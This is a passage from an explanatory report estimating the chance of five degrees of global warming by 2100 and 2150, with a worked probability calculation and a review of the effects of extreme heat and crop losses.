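- Warming has sped up from about 0.05 degrees per decade in the mid-twentieth century to about 0.31, which they attribute partly to cleaner air and perhaps partly to stronger feedbacks.
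- Ten of the 16 tipping elements would raise the global temperature.
- Most known interactions between tipping elements are destabilising, and in one model a temporary overshoot of temperature targets raised the risk of tipping by up to 72%.
- Over the past 485 million years, each doubling of carbon dioxide has gone with about eight degrees of warming.

The last figure, eight degrees per doubling, does not settle the question, because it comes from comparing geological ages millions of years long, during which continents moved and ice sheets came and went. Today's concentration is about 0.62 of a doubling, so at that rate the carbon dioxide already in the air would eventually cause five degrees of warming. That result assumes the concentration stays fixed, and the Pliocene, with carbon dioxide near today's level, was only about three degrees warmer.

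The paper's example of a cascade is also weaker than it looks. In that example, melting ice in the Arctic and Greenland slows the Atlantic overturning, which dries the Amazon, which releases carbon. But the paper's supplement reports newer evidence that a weaker overturning would bring more rain to the southern Amazon, and that meltwater from West Antarctica may help to stabilise the overturning. Even if every step happened, the ice and the forest would add about 0.6 degrees of warming and the change in the ocean would cause 0.5 degrees of cooling, according to the catalogue's figures.

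Cascades are still a concern because Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect interactions between tipping elements to lower the temperature at which they tip overall. But interactions change when each element tips more than how much warming it adds. If two degrees of warming somehow triggered every warming element in the catalogue with a best-estimate threshold of four degrees or less, the high estimates would add about 1.3 degrees, most of it within a few centuries, for a total of about 3.3. Gradual thaw and weaker carbon sinks would raise that total, and the catalogue may be missing something, but the known elements do not add enough warming to reach five degrees.

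Deutloff and two colleagues tested part of the idea. In their model, carbon from permafrost and the Amazon raised the average chance of tipping under SSP2-4.5 from 64% to 67% and set off no cascades. They did not model physical links such as meltwater slowing Atlantic currents, so they did not rule cascades out. One of the three, Timothy Lenton, also co-wrote the 2018 hothouse paper, so the team was hardly hostile to the idea.

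Ripple and colleagues say science has no precise answer to whether the world is at risk of starting on a hothouse trajectory, and that the thresholds, the interaction of feedbacks with climate sensitivity and the speed of any cascade are all uncertain. They conclude that governments should act as a precaution, which is reasonable as policy but does not give a forecaster a probability. Their chart of IPCC projections shows 3.3 degrees of warming in 2300 under SSP2-4.5, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6, so a hothouse under current policies would need feedbacks that those projections lack.

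News reports tend to leave out the timescale, though Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* correctly describes the hothouse as a long-term state about five degrees warmer. Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who worked on neither paper, told Eos that this outcome was unlikely but deserved concern because it was severe and still plausible. In Inside Climate News' *Accelerated Global Warming Could Lock Earth Into a Hothouse Future*, Ripple explained that ice sheets could go on collapsing after the global temperature had stabilised. That is true, and it is good evidence that some changes are irreversible, but not that the temperature itself would keep climbing.

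### Why the Earth will not turn into Venus

A runaway greenhouse is a much more extreme outcome, in which the oceans boil away and the surface becomes hundreds of degrees hotter. The word "runaway" causes some confusion because researchers also use it for self-sustaining change within a single ice sheet or forest.

Warming ordinarily stops because a hotter surface sends more heat to space. In a very hot, wet atmosphere, water vapour blocks so much of that heat that the loss reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this limit, it heats until the oceans have evaporated. In 2013 Colin Goldblatt and colleagues calculated the limit at 282 watts per square metre. The Earth now absorbs about 240, but they found that it would absorb 294 with a steam-filled atmosphere. A runaway state could therefore sustain itself in theory, but they judged that human emissions were probably too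 small to start one.

Jérémy Leconte and colleagues used a three-dimensional model in the same year. In it, dry regions of the atmosphere let extra heat escape, and runaway warming began only when sunlight was about 10% stronger than it is today. The Sun brightens by roughly 1% every hundred million years, so it would take about a billion years to reach that level. The geological record is consistent with this. Around 50 million years ago, the world was more than ten degrees warmer than before industrialization, with almost no polar ice, and it cooled again.

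### How to add these feedbacks without counting them twice

Adding every feedback to a published warming range would count some of them twice, because the range already includes them. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) includes the effects of water vapour, clouds and sea ice, so a forecaster who assumes a high ECS because of strong feedbacks should not then add warming from the loss of summer sea ice.

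Emulators also include part of the carbon cycle. Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024) describe in *fair-calibrate v1.4.1* how they tune FaIR, the emulator used for many of the new scenarios' warming figures. They generate many possible settings from 49 complex climate models and the IPCC's ranges, then keep only those that match observed temperatures, ocean heat and other evidence. The carbon-cycle settings come from 11 models, according to the *FaIR calibration data*. The emulator's range therefore already includes some uncertainty about how much carbon land and sea will absorb, and adding a separate allowance for weaker carbon sinks would count much of that uncertainty twice.

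In the main projections, earlier generations of the big climate models all used the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so the spread of results left out uncertainty in the carbon cycle. Hausfather reports that the CMIP7 models that can simulate the carbon cycle will start from emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves. Modellers will still set methane and nitrous oxide concentrations in advance.

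Emulators mainly lack carbon from processes that the underlying models leave out. Sarofim's *FaIR-Weather Feedbacks* adds five such processes to the emulator FaIR: gradual permafrost thaw, abrupt thaw, Amazon dieback, methane from expanding wetlands, and damage to plants from the ozone that methane produces. An emulator tuned to past data already includes the effect of past thaw, so Sarofim avoided double counting by subtracting the permafrost carbon that would escape if the temperature stayed constant.

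Across Rennert's emissions paths, the five feedbacks raised median warming in 2100 by about 0.2 degrees and the 95th percentile by more than 0.4. Gradual thaw contributed the most and Amazon dieback the least. The chance of radiative forcing above 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 rose from 0.9% to 3%. A small shift in the middle of a distribution can triple a probability in the tail, so omitting feedbacks affects the estimated chance of five degrees more than it affects the central forecast.

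Adding these results to those of Deutloff and colleagues would double-count abrupt thaw and the Amazon. Deutloff's group left out gradual thaw, Sarofim left out permafrost collapse, and neither included wildfire. ICCI's *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2026) summarises a January 2026 study, which found that abrupt thaw and fires together cut the remaining carbon budget for two degrees by 17%. If that budget is around 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the cut is equivalent to about 0.08 degrees of warming.

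For 2100, a fair adjustment to an emulator's results adds about 0.2 degrees to the central estimate and 0.4 to 0.6 degrees to the upper end. That would raise the top of FaIR's 90% range for the High scenario from 4.4 degrees to nearly five.

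## How to estimate the chance of passing five degrees

A range such as 2.6 to 4.4 degrees for the High scenario shows how the climate might respond to one set of emissions. To estimate the overall chance of passing five degrees, a forecaster has to weight the chance under each emissions path by the probability of that path. The scenario developers do not supply those probabilities.

### What the emulator gives for each scenario

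Hausfather ran the CMIP7 scenarios through 841 versions of the emulator FaIR.

| | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Median warming in 2100 | 2.9 degrees | 3.3 degrees |
| 90% range in 2100 | 2.2–3.9 | 2.6–4.4 |
| Chance of more than 4 degrees by 2150 | about 25% | about 60% |

Under the Medium scenario, the chance of reaching four degrees is about 3% by 2100 and eventually rises to about 50% if emissions continue. Under the High scenario, about 20% of the runs reach five degrees by 2150.

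Too few of these runs reach five degrees by 2100 for counting them to give a reliable estimate. A 1% chance would be about eight runs out of 841, and a 0.1% chance about one. Such small chances are also sensitive to small changes in warming. When Hausfather and colleagues ran a placeholder version of Medium, the median was 2.8 degrees and the chance of four degrees was about 2%. The final version is 0.1 degrees warmer, and its chance of four degrees is 1.5 times as large.

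The 841 versions have a median equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 3 degrees and a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.1, almost the same as the IPCC's, so they do not reflect the higher estimates of 2026. Gyuleva and colleagues write that simple climate models may need recalibrating if the faster-warming models turn out to be more realistic.

### A worked estimate for 2100

The calculation below is a rough approximation, not a published result. It fits a curve to the emulator's figures, weights each path, and then allows for a more sensitive climate.

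The curve is a lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the warming follows a bell curve. It has a longer upper side, as warming ranges usually do. For High, the steps are:

1. Divide the 95th percentile by the median and take the natural logarithm: ln(4.4 ÷ 3.3) = 0.288.
2. Divide by 1.645, the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile of a bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.175.
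3. Find how far away five degrees is: ln(5 ÷ 3.3) = 0.416, or 2.4 standard deviations.
4. Look up the chance of a result at least that far above the median, which is about 0.9%.

The same steps give about a 0.1% chance of passing five degrees under Medium. The curve gives a 3.7% chance of passing four degrees under Medium, compared with about 3% in the emulator, so it fits reasonably well but is slightly high. For five degrees, an ordinary bell curve would give about 0.5% under High and 0.03% under Medium. A handful of extreme runs is too few to choose confidently between the two curves.

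Venmans and Carr (2022) also weighted scenarios in this way. They reviewed expert forecasts, technology costs and fossil fuel supply, and argued that emissions far above those under current policies, or far below those under current pledges, are relatively unlikely. They used this assessment to estimate overall temperature probabilities for financial stress tests.

This example gives High a weight of 10%, Medium 40%, and all lower paths 50%. The 10% covers every path closer to High than to Medium, so the chance of reaching High's total emissions could still be 5%. Recent trends support putting most of the weight on Medium and below. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), and in 2025 emissions were about the same as in 2024.

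The allowance for a more sensitive climate comes from Gyuleva's group, whose best estimate of the transient climate response (TCR) is 2.25 degrees, 25% above the IPCC's 1.8. Multiplying all warming by 1.25 turns a run that reached four degrees into one that reaches five, so the chance of five degrees after this adjustment equals the chance of four degrees before it.

| Path | Weight | Chance of five degrees, IPCC sensitivity | Chance of five degrees, all warming 25% higher |
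|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 0.9% | 14% |
| Medium | 40% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Lower paths | 50% | counted as zero | counted as zero |
| Weighted total | | 0.1% | 3% |

A forecaster who gives the higher sensitivity a one-quarter chance of being right gets a chance of passing five degrees of 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 3%, or about 0.8%. One quarter seems fair for a single new result that other scientists have received with some caution. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026), the climate scientist Steven Sherwood calls the conclusion plausible, Drew Shindell is not yet convinced that trends in radiation are a good test of models, and Gyuleva says the result needs confirming with other evidence.

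The one-quarter chance has to apply to the final probabilities, not to the warming. One quarter of a 25% rise is about 6%, which would take TCR from 1.8 to 1.9, the estimate suggested earlier. But adding 6% to the warming in every run gives a total chance of only about 0.3%. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that the climate is much more sensitive, and averaging the warming first understates that risk.

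The estimate depends less on the emissions weights than on how strongly one believes in the higher sensitivity. Doubling the High path's weight from 10% to 20%, at the expense of the lower paths, raises the estimate from 0.8% to 1.2%, and halving the weight to 5% lowers the estimate to 0.6%. Moving from no belief in the higher sensitivity to complete belief raises the estimate about twentyfold.

### What could make the estimate too high or too low

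The example raises all warming since the nineteenth century by 25%, including the 1.4 degrees that have already happened, which a new estimate of sensitivity cannot change. If only future warming is 25% higher, the total chance of passing five degrees under the higher sensitivity falls from 3% to about 1.3%. Aris's claim that existing policies lead to 3.25 degrees instead of 2.6 has the same problem, since raising only the remaining 1.2 degrees by a quarter gives 2.9. The true effect may be somewhat larger if air pollution has hidden part of the past warming.

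Keeping the same relative spread around a higher centre may also overstate the chance of passing five degrees. The IPCC's upper limit for TCR is 33% above its best estimate, whereas the upper limit from Gyuleva's group is only 16% above theirs. If the spread of warming in 2100 were also halved, the total chance would be about 0.15%, almost the same as before the centre was raised. That is probably too low, because the group's range is narrower than its evidence supports and warming in 2100 also depends on how much carbon the land and sea absorb, which TCR does not cover. Cutting the spread by a quarter instead gives about 1%.

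Omitted feedbacks, such as carbon from thawing ground, would instead raise the chance. With the adjustment suggested earlier, High's median would be 3.5 degrees and its 95th percentile 4.9, and its chance of passing five degrees would be about 4% instead of 0.9%. Under Medium, the chance would be a little over 1%. The weighted total would be about 0.9% even with the IPCC's sensitivity, so these feedbacks change the estimate about as much as the dispute over TCR does.

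The emulator may also underestimate warming slightly. Hausfather notes that for the old very high scenarios, it gives 0.1 to 0.3 degrees less warming late this century than the IPCC's assessment. Adding 0.2 degrees to every run of the High scenario would nearly double that scenario's chance of passing five degrees.

Combining the omitted feedbacks with a one-quarter chance that future warming is 25% higher gives a chance of about 1.5%. Emissions could easily turn out lower than the weights assume, since governments have tended to strengthen their policies. A reasonable estimate of the chance of passing five degrees by 2100 is therefore about 1%, though anything from 0.2% to 4% is defensible.

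### The chance after 2100

For 2150, most of the figures come directly from the emulator. High has a 20% chance of passing five degrees, and a curve fitted to Medium's results suggests a 3% or 4% chance. With the same weights, the total is about 3%. If all warming is 25% higher, the chance of passing five degrees equals the original chance of passing four, which is 60% for High and 25% for Medium, and the total rises to 16%. If the higher sensitivity has a one-in-four chance of being correct, the combined estimate is about 7%.

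The weights are probably too high for 2150, because governments would have another fifty years to cut emissions, although thawing ground would also release carbon during that time. A chance of about 5% seems reasonable, with a range of perhaps 2% to 15%.

*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides a check that does not use the CMIP7 scenarios. It combined 10,000 emissions paths from the expert survey by Rennert and colleagues with 1,001 versions of FaIR. The chance that radiative forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre was 0.5% in 2100, 7% in 2150 and 20% in 2300. That much forcing is a reasonable proxy for five degrees of warming, since the central estimate for SSP5-8.5 is 4.6 degrees in 2100.

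The 20% estimate for 2300 deserves the least trust, because the expert survey is already dated and the experts had no track record of forecasting that far ahead. Still, the increase from 0.5% for 2100 to 7% for 2150 is close to the pattern in the worked example.

Sarofim's group also shows why emissions alone are a poor guide to extreme warming. Only about 3 in 10,000 of their paths had higher annual emissions in 2100 than SSP5-8.5, but about 17 times as many passed 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing. The difference arises mostly because the carbon cycle and methane are uncertain, so moderately high emissions can lead to very high concentrations.

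Adding a new source of uncertainty almost always makes extremes more likely, even if it is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming follows a bell curve around 2.8 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.6. The chance of passing five degrees is then about 1 in 8,000. Adding a second, unrelated uncertainty of the same size raises the standard deviation to 0.85 and the chance to about 1 in 200, although the central estimate is still 2.8. An estimate that leaves out a real uncertainty will therefore probably understate the chance of extreme warming.

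### Other current forecasts

Several groups have published forecasts of warming in 2100 that allow for uncertainty in both emissions and the climate. None of the three in the table gives a headline figure for the chance of passing five degrees, so the last column estimates it using the same lognormal fit as the worked example.

Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2025* (2025) varies economic growth, population, fuel prices and the cost of clean technology, and projects each country's policies from what has driven policy in the past. The table compares its forecast with forecasts by Liu and Raftery and by Sarofim's group.

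| Forecast | Central estimate | Published range | Implied chance of five degrees in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Raftery | 2.8 | 2.1–3.9 (90%) | 0.2% |
| Sarofim and colleagues | 2.8 | 1.7–4.2 (90%) | 0.9% |
| Rhodium Group | 2.8 (average) | 2.3–3.4 (67%) | 0.2% |

The forecasts have the same central estimate, but their implied chances of passing five degrees differ by a factor of more than four because their ranges have different widths. A forecaster therefore can't work out the chance of extreme warming from the central estimate alone. None of these forecasts includes the higher sensitivity estimates of 2026, and a forecaster who gives those estimates some weight should arrive at a higher chance than most of those in the last column.

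Forecasts of warming under current policies have similar central estimates. UNEP's 2026 report gives 2.8 degrees by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 if countries also meet their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Some news reports give the lower figure for current policies. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expect nearly three degrees on their middle path, and a few of their hundreds of simulations are far warmer, according to Inside Climate News' *Post-COP 30 Modeling Shows World Is Far Off Track for Climate Goals*.

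### What climate experts expect

Surveys ask scientists how warm they think the world will get. The most detailed, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024), received answers from 211 IPCC authors, 23% of those contacted. Their median estimate of the highest warming by 2100 was 2.7 degrees, and 86% expected more than two degrees. The median chance they gave to three degrees was 50%.

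That is more pessimistic than the worked example, where the chance of three degrees by 2100 is a little under 30% with the IPCC's sensitivity. To get close to 50%, the example would need weights of about 20% on High and 80% on Medium, which would double the estimated chance of five degrees from 0.8% to 1.6%. Five degrees would therefore remain unlikely even if we accepted the experts' view of emissions.

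Several reasons count against adopting the experts' median outright. Common Dreams reported that after a similar survey by The Guardian, the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe wrote of the decisions that will shape future warming, "We are not experts in that". Wynes and colleagues had predicted that authors who study ways to cut emissions would be more optimistic than those who study damage. The first group did give a lower median chance of three degrees, 40% compared with 60%, but the two groups' estimates of peak warming did not differ significantly.

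The answers were also hard to reconcile. The median respondent expected net zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2075, which usually goes with less than two degrees of warming in IPCC scenarios, but most respondents expected more than two. Respondents may have doubted the scenarios, expected a stronger climate response or read the questions differently. Wynes and colleagues also found that respondents with unusually high or low estimates tended to think their colleagues agreed with them, so a scientist who reports what "most experts" believe may be describing their own view.

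Earlier surveys had similar results. In one, 60% of the IPCC's physical science authors thought three degrees or more was likely by 2100, and in another, 77% of IPCC authors and editors expected at least 2.5 degrees. These percentages are shares of people, so the first result does not mean that warming of three degrees or more has a 60% chance.

The surveys provide almost no evidence about five degrees. Wynes and colleagues asked each respondent for a single estimate of peak warming, and one of the 211 answered ten degrees. That share, about 0.5%, is not a probability of passing five degrees, although it is close to some estimates of one. The ten-degree answer could be a considered view or a typing error.

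### Why older estimates were higher

The best-known older estimate is by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who argued in *Climate Shock* (2015) that the world had about a 10% chance of eventually warming by more than six degrees if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. That is far higher than in the worked example, where the chance of six degrees by 2100 is below 0.1%.

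Most of the gap arises because Wagner and Weitzman estimated eventual warming at a fixed concentration, not warming by 2100. Going from 278 to 700 parts per million is about 1.33 doublings, so six degrees of eventual warming requires an ECS of 6 ÷ 1.33, or 4.5 degrees. A lognormal curve through the IPCC's current best estimate of three degrees and upper limit of five gives nearly a 10% chance of an ECS above 4.5, so the odds of six degrees of eventual warming at 700 parts per million have hardly changed since Wagner and Weitzman's estimate.

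Scientists have since narrowed the range of sensitivity, which makes an ECS of seven or eight degrees much less likely. But the current best estimate of three degrees is higher than the middle of the curve that Wagner and Weitzman used, which offsets much of the reduction in the chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees.

The post *Good news on climate change* argues that the risk of more than six degrees now looks much lower than Wagner and Weitzman's work suggested. Its two authors disagree a fair amount about the absolute risk but agree on the direction of the change. The strongest case for a lower risk comes from emissions. If countries cut emissions soon enough to hold greenhouse gases at 600 parts per million instead of 700, warming would reach six degrees only if ECS were at least 5.4, and the chance of six degrees would fall from nearly 10% to about 3%.

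Expectations about emissions have also changed at the top of the range. According to Rhodium Group, shortly before the 2015 Paris Agreement the IPCC gave a 90% range of 2.5 to 7.8 degrees by 2100 without additional efforts to cut emissions. Current forecasts allow policies to develop, so part of the difference comes from the assumptions. Wagner's view of emissions is now fairly moderate. *Probable Climates* (Kim, Behrndt and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia Business School analysis that he co-wrote, judges the most probable paths to be SSP2-4.5 and Archipelagos, a scenario from the oil company Shell.

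### Common errors in quoting the odds

People often quote the warming range for one scenario as if it covered all possible emissions. The Medium scenario's range is 2.2 to 3.9 degrees, but when Sarofim's group let emissions vary, the range was 1.7 to 4.2. Alarming claims can contain the same error. "A 20% chance of five degrees by 2150" is true only if the world follows the High scenario. If that scenario has a 10% weight, it adds two percentage points to the total chance.

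The chance of passing five degrees is about five times as high by 2150 as by 2100, so a forecast that stops at 2100 leaves out most of the risk, even though some people born this century will live to 2150. Presenting a figure for eventual warming, such as Wagner and Weitzman's 10%, as a forecast for 2100 overstates the risk by that date.

Another error is to treat the highest scenario as a limit on emissions, since the scenario developers say that real emissions could fall outside their range. The worked example makes this simplification too, giving no weight to anything well above High. About 1.5% of the paths that Sarofim's group used had higher total emissions up to 2100 than SSP3-7.0, an older high scenario with a median warming of 3.7 degrees. Giving such a path a 1% chance would add about 0.05 percentage points to the example's first total of 0.1%, and about 0.3 points to the 3% under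 the higher sensitivity.

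## What five degrees of warming would do to people, food and nature

A 1% chance of five degrees of warming by 2100, or a 5% chance by 2150, matters because of the harm it would cause. Researchers know less about that harm than about the warming itself, partly because few study such high temperatures.

### How much research reaches four degrees and above

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted how often IPCC reports mention each temperature, to find out which ones climate research covers. In the reports published from 2013 to 2019, temperatures of three degrees or more made up just over 10% of mentions, and six degrees or more made up less than 1%. A follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues), found that only 14% of mentions in the IPCC's sixth assessment were above two degrees, and about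 half were of 1.5 degrees.

Even these counts overstate the coverage of high temperatures. When the team checked a sample of mentions of temperatures above four degrees, only 10% to 40% were about a change in global temperature. Many of the others were about local warming or climate sensitivity. The IPCC's 2014 volume on impacts mentions eight degrees three times, once about local warming in the Arctic and once about the temperature that suits salmon.

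Counting mentions is a rough method, though. A commenter under an online copy of the second paper objected that most studies of impacts use RCP8.5, which leads to about 4.3 degrees of warming late this century, and that many pair it with a storyline in which poor countries stay poor, making the results too gloomy. The lead author replied that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the last two assessments, much less than the shift in the temperatures mentioned. Both points can be true. Many studies describe the last decades of this century under RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, so they cover a world about four degrees warmer fairly well. Few go further, and most figures for five degrees are extrapolations.

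### Heat and the limits of the body

Humid heat is more dangerous than dry heat because people cool themselves by sweating, and sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. Scientists measure heat and humidity together with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and air blowing past it. Evaporation cools the cloth as it cools skin. In fully humid air no water can evaporate, so the wet-bulb reading equals the ordinary temperature. Air at 40 degrees and 50% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 degrees.

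The body's core is normally at 37 degrees, and it can lose heat only if the skin is cooler, at about 35 degrees or less. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35, sweating cannot cool the skin below 35, so even a fit person resting in the shade with plenty of water would eventually die. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed this theoretical limit in 2010. They calculated that global warming of around seven degrees would start to make some regions uninhabitable, and that 11 or 12 degrees would bring such heat to the places where most people now live. By that test, almost everywhere would still be habitable at five degrees.

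Huber later helped to show that the limit was too high. Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, used results from laboratory trials in which young, healthy adults did very light activity in hot, humid air. At a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 degrees, their core temperatures began to rise without levelling off. The limit was lower in hotter, drier air because people could not sweat fast enough. About six hours above the limit brings a risk of heat illness or death.

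A longer trial has since supported the lower limit. Researchers exposed volunteers to extreme conditions for nine hours and found that the limit lay between 26 and 31 degrees (EHN, *New research finds humans may overheat faster than we thought*). Only a few volunteers could not finish (The Invading Sea, 2025). The researchers estimated that heatstroke would set in after about ten hours.

Estimates of exposure depend heavily on which limit is used. Vecellio's group combined 12 climate models with the population projected for 2050. At four degrees of warming, people would spend about 1,080 billion hours a year beyond the measured limit, but only 5.6 billion beyond the theoretical one, which is less than an hour per person.

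At four degrees of warming, about 2.7 billion people would face at least a week a year beyond the measured limit, 1.5 billion at least a month and 364 million at least three months. A week here means 56 hours, or seven eight-hour periods that need not fall on consecutive days. The hours vary greatly from city to city.

| City | Hours a year beyond the measured limit at 2 degrees | At 3 degrees | At 4 degrees |
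|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hudaydah, Yemen | 340 | 1,276 | 2,407 |
| Lahore | 147 | 447 | 1,014 |
| Delhi | 39 | 171 | 557 |
| Shanghai | 19 | 101 | 328 |
| Lagos | 1 | 12 | 109 |
| Chicago | 1 | 6 | 32 |

Vecellio and colleagues' estimates stop at four degrees of warming. The worldwide total quadrupled between two and three degrees and tripled between three and four. If it grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between four and five, it would reach 2,200 to 2,700 billion person-hours a year, or roughly 240 to 300 hours for the average person. This range is a guess based on three estimates, but the total at five degrees is very likely to be well above the total at four.

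Hours of exposure do not translate directly into deaths. The volunteers were not used to the heat, whereas people in hot countries adapt to it over about two weeks. In 2022 the wet-bulb temperature in Jacobabad, Pakistan, reached 33 degrees on several days of a heatwave across South Asia, yet early reports gave a toll of only 90 deaths. However, the limit is lower for people who are old, sick, doing hard labour or in direct sunlight, and the trials tested none of these conditions.

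Air conditioning would prevent most deaths from heat at four or five degrees if people could afford it and the power stayed on. The cheaper evaporative coolers common in poor countries work poorly in humid air. Farm and construction workers would have to avoid the hottest hours, and a power cut during a heatwave would be far more dangerous than it is today.

### What happens to harvests

Researchers estimate future harvests in two ways. Crop models simulate how plants grow in a given soil, climate and carbon dioxide concentration. Statistical studies measure how past harvests changed with the weather and apply that relationship to a hotter climate. Both methods predict large losses of maize, but their predictions for wheat differ.

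The table shows results from 12 crop models under SSP5-8.5 for 2069 to 2099, when the world would be roughly four degrees warmer. In the simulations, farmers keep their current methods. The last column comes from *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* (2022), which pools published crop simulations.

| Crop | Change in world production from 1983–2013 (middle half of results) | Median change per degree of warming, without adaptation |
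|---|---|---|
| Maize | −24% (−38% to −7%) | −7.1% |
| Wheat | +18% (−2% to +39%) | −3.7% |
| Soybean | −2% (−21% to +17%) | −4.0% |
| Rice | +2% (−15% to +12%) | −2.3% |

Much of the gain in wheat comes from extra carbon dioxide, which speeds up photosynthesis in wheat, rice and soybeans. Maize benefits much less because it already concentrates the gas inside its leaves. When modellers held carbon dioxide at its 2015 level, the same warming cut maize production by 30% and wheat production by 15%.

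This fertilisation effect would probably be weaker in a real five-degree world than in the simulations, because the CO2 concentration would probably be lower. Under SSP5-8.5, the concentration exceeds 1,100 parts per million by 2099, but five degrees is now more likely to come from a sensitive climate than from emissions on that scale. In the High scenario, the concentration would be only about 650 parts per million in 2100 if land and sea kept absorbing about half of the emissions. In the crop models, the fertilisation effect at 700 parts per million is about 20% for wheat and 7% for maize. Combined with the losses from warming alone, this leaves wheat up by about 5% and maize down by about 23%.

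Statistical studies project worse wheat harvests than crop models do, which predict gains in much of North America and northern China. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (2025), by the Climate Impact Lab, uses harvest records for six staple crops in more than 12,600 regions. It estimates that each degree of warming cuts production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Five degrees is 3.6 degrees above today's level, so if losses grew in proportion to warming, they would reach about 430 kilocalories, or 16%. Under very high emissions, it projects that maize yields would fall by about 45% in the United States, and wheat yields by 30% to 40% in the United States, Canada, China and Russia.

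Neither harvest records nor crop models are clearly better for forecasting yields at five degrees. The records include few summers that hot, and carbon dioxide rises at about the same rate everywhere, which makes its effect on harvests hard to detect. Crop models include both heat and carbon dioxide, but they differ widely on how much carbon dioxide helps crops.

Researchers also disagree about how much farmers can adapt. In the pooled simulations, adaptation cuts the average loss from 11% to 4.6%. The Climate Impact Lab used evidence of how farmers have behaved and found that adaptation and rising incomes would offset only about a third of the losses by 2100. Rice benefits most, avoiding 79% of its losses, while wheat hardly benefits. Adaptation probably works better in the simulations because modellers can have every farmer switch to the right variety at the right time.

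Researchers have also reached different conclusions from much the same data. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture* (2017) combined 1,010 published estimates and found that warming alone would reduce the yields of the four main crops in almost all locations. *Extended crop yield meta-analysis data do not support upward SCC revision* (2025) reanalysed an enlarged dataset, allowing for adaptation and the effect of carbon dioxide on crops. It disputes the case for raising the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by each extra tonne of emissions. Its projections run up to five degrees, but they pair each level of warming with a matching rise in carbon dioxide. They probably overstate the benefit to crops if the climate is highly sensitive, because the same warming would then come with less carbon dioxide.

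A 16% loss of calories would not mean that 16% of people starve, because livestock eat about a third of the world's crop calories and some of that grain could feed people instead. The losses are also relative to a world without further warming, in which better seeds and farming methods would probably keep raising yields. But when food is scarce, prices rise, and poor families cannot outbid richer buyers of animal feed. The poorest regions would also lose about 28% of their yields under very high emissions, largely because cassava does badly.

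Farming could also move towards the poles, but cool regions do not always have good soil or enough roads and storage. Near the equator, there are no crops from hotter places to replace the current ones. *Climate change threatens crop diversity at low latitudes* (2025) examined 30 types of crop and found that even at 1.5 to 2 degrees of warming, some equatorial cropland would have a climate in which farmers today grow none of them. The affected area increases considerably above two degrees.

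### Bad harvests in several countries at once

Countries usually cover a bad harvest with imports, which works only if the exporters have grain to sell. The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine supply 87% of the world's maize exports. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the chance of all four losing more than 10% of their harvest in the same year is almost zero today, 7% at two degrees of warming and 86% at four. The paper measures warming from the 1980s and 1990s, so its four degrees is about 4.5 on the standard baseline.

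Most of the 86% reflects a permanent decline in yields that farmers and traders would see coming for decades, rather than the chance of a sudden shock. Tigchelaar and colleagues measured losses against average yields for 1999 to 2008. At four degrees, the average American harvest is 46% smaller than that, so a normal year counts as a failure. The researchers also assumed that plant breeders make no progress on heat tolerance. Even a gradual decline this large would be serious, because total production in the four countries would fall by 139 million tonnes, more than the 125 million tonnes of maize that the whole world exports.

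Other assumptions made the estimate too low. The calculation treated the weather in different regions as independent, but the jet stream, a band of fast winds high in the atmosphere, can cause extreme weather in several regions at once. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* (2023) argues that climate and crop models miss part of this risk.

Dangerous harvest failures can happen below five degrees of warming. In *Increasing risks of crop failure and water scarcity in global breadbaskets*, Caparas, Zobel and colleagues (2021) used crop models under RCP8.5 and defined a failure as a yield at least 10% below the 1998 to 2017 average. Without carbon dioxide fertilisation, the projected chance of a failure in any year between 2041 and 2060 was 42% for wheat and at least 50% for maize, rice and soybeans. Including fertilisation lowered these chances.

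*Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) puts the chance of at least one year of record-shattering maize drought by 2099 at 52% under SSP2-4.5 and 60% under SSP5-8.5. In such a year, drought covers a share of the main maize regions at least five percentage points above the previous record. Most of these droughts came from moderately severe conditions in several regions at once.

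Rainfall projections also differ so much between climate models that the choice of model can matter more than an extra two degrees of warming. Carbon Brief's *Limiting global warming to 2C would not ‘rule out’ extreme impacts* reports on a 2026 study of drought in the main farming regions, in which 10 of 42 models projected more frequent droughts at two degrees of warming than the average model did at four.

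### How far the sea would rise

Sea level responds slowly to warming, so it would keep rising long after 2100. The IPCC's 2021 report gives the following estimates. Those for 2100 and 2300 assume SSP5-8.5 and are relative to the average sea level from 1995 to 2014.

| Date | Projected rise | If ice sheets collapse faster |
|---|---|---|
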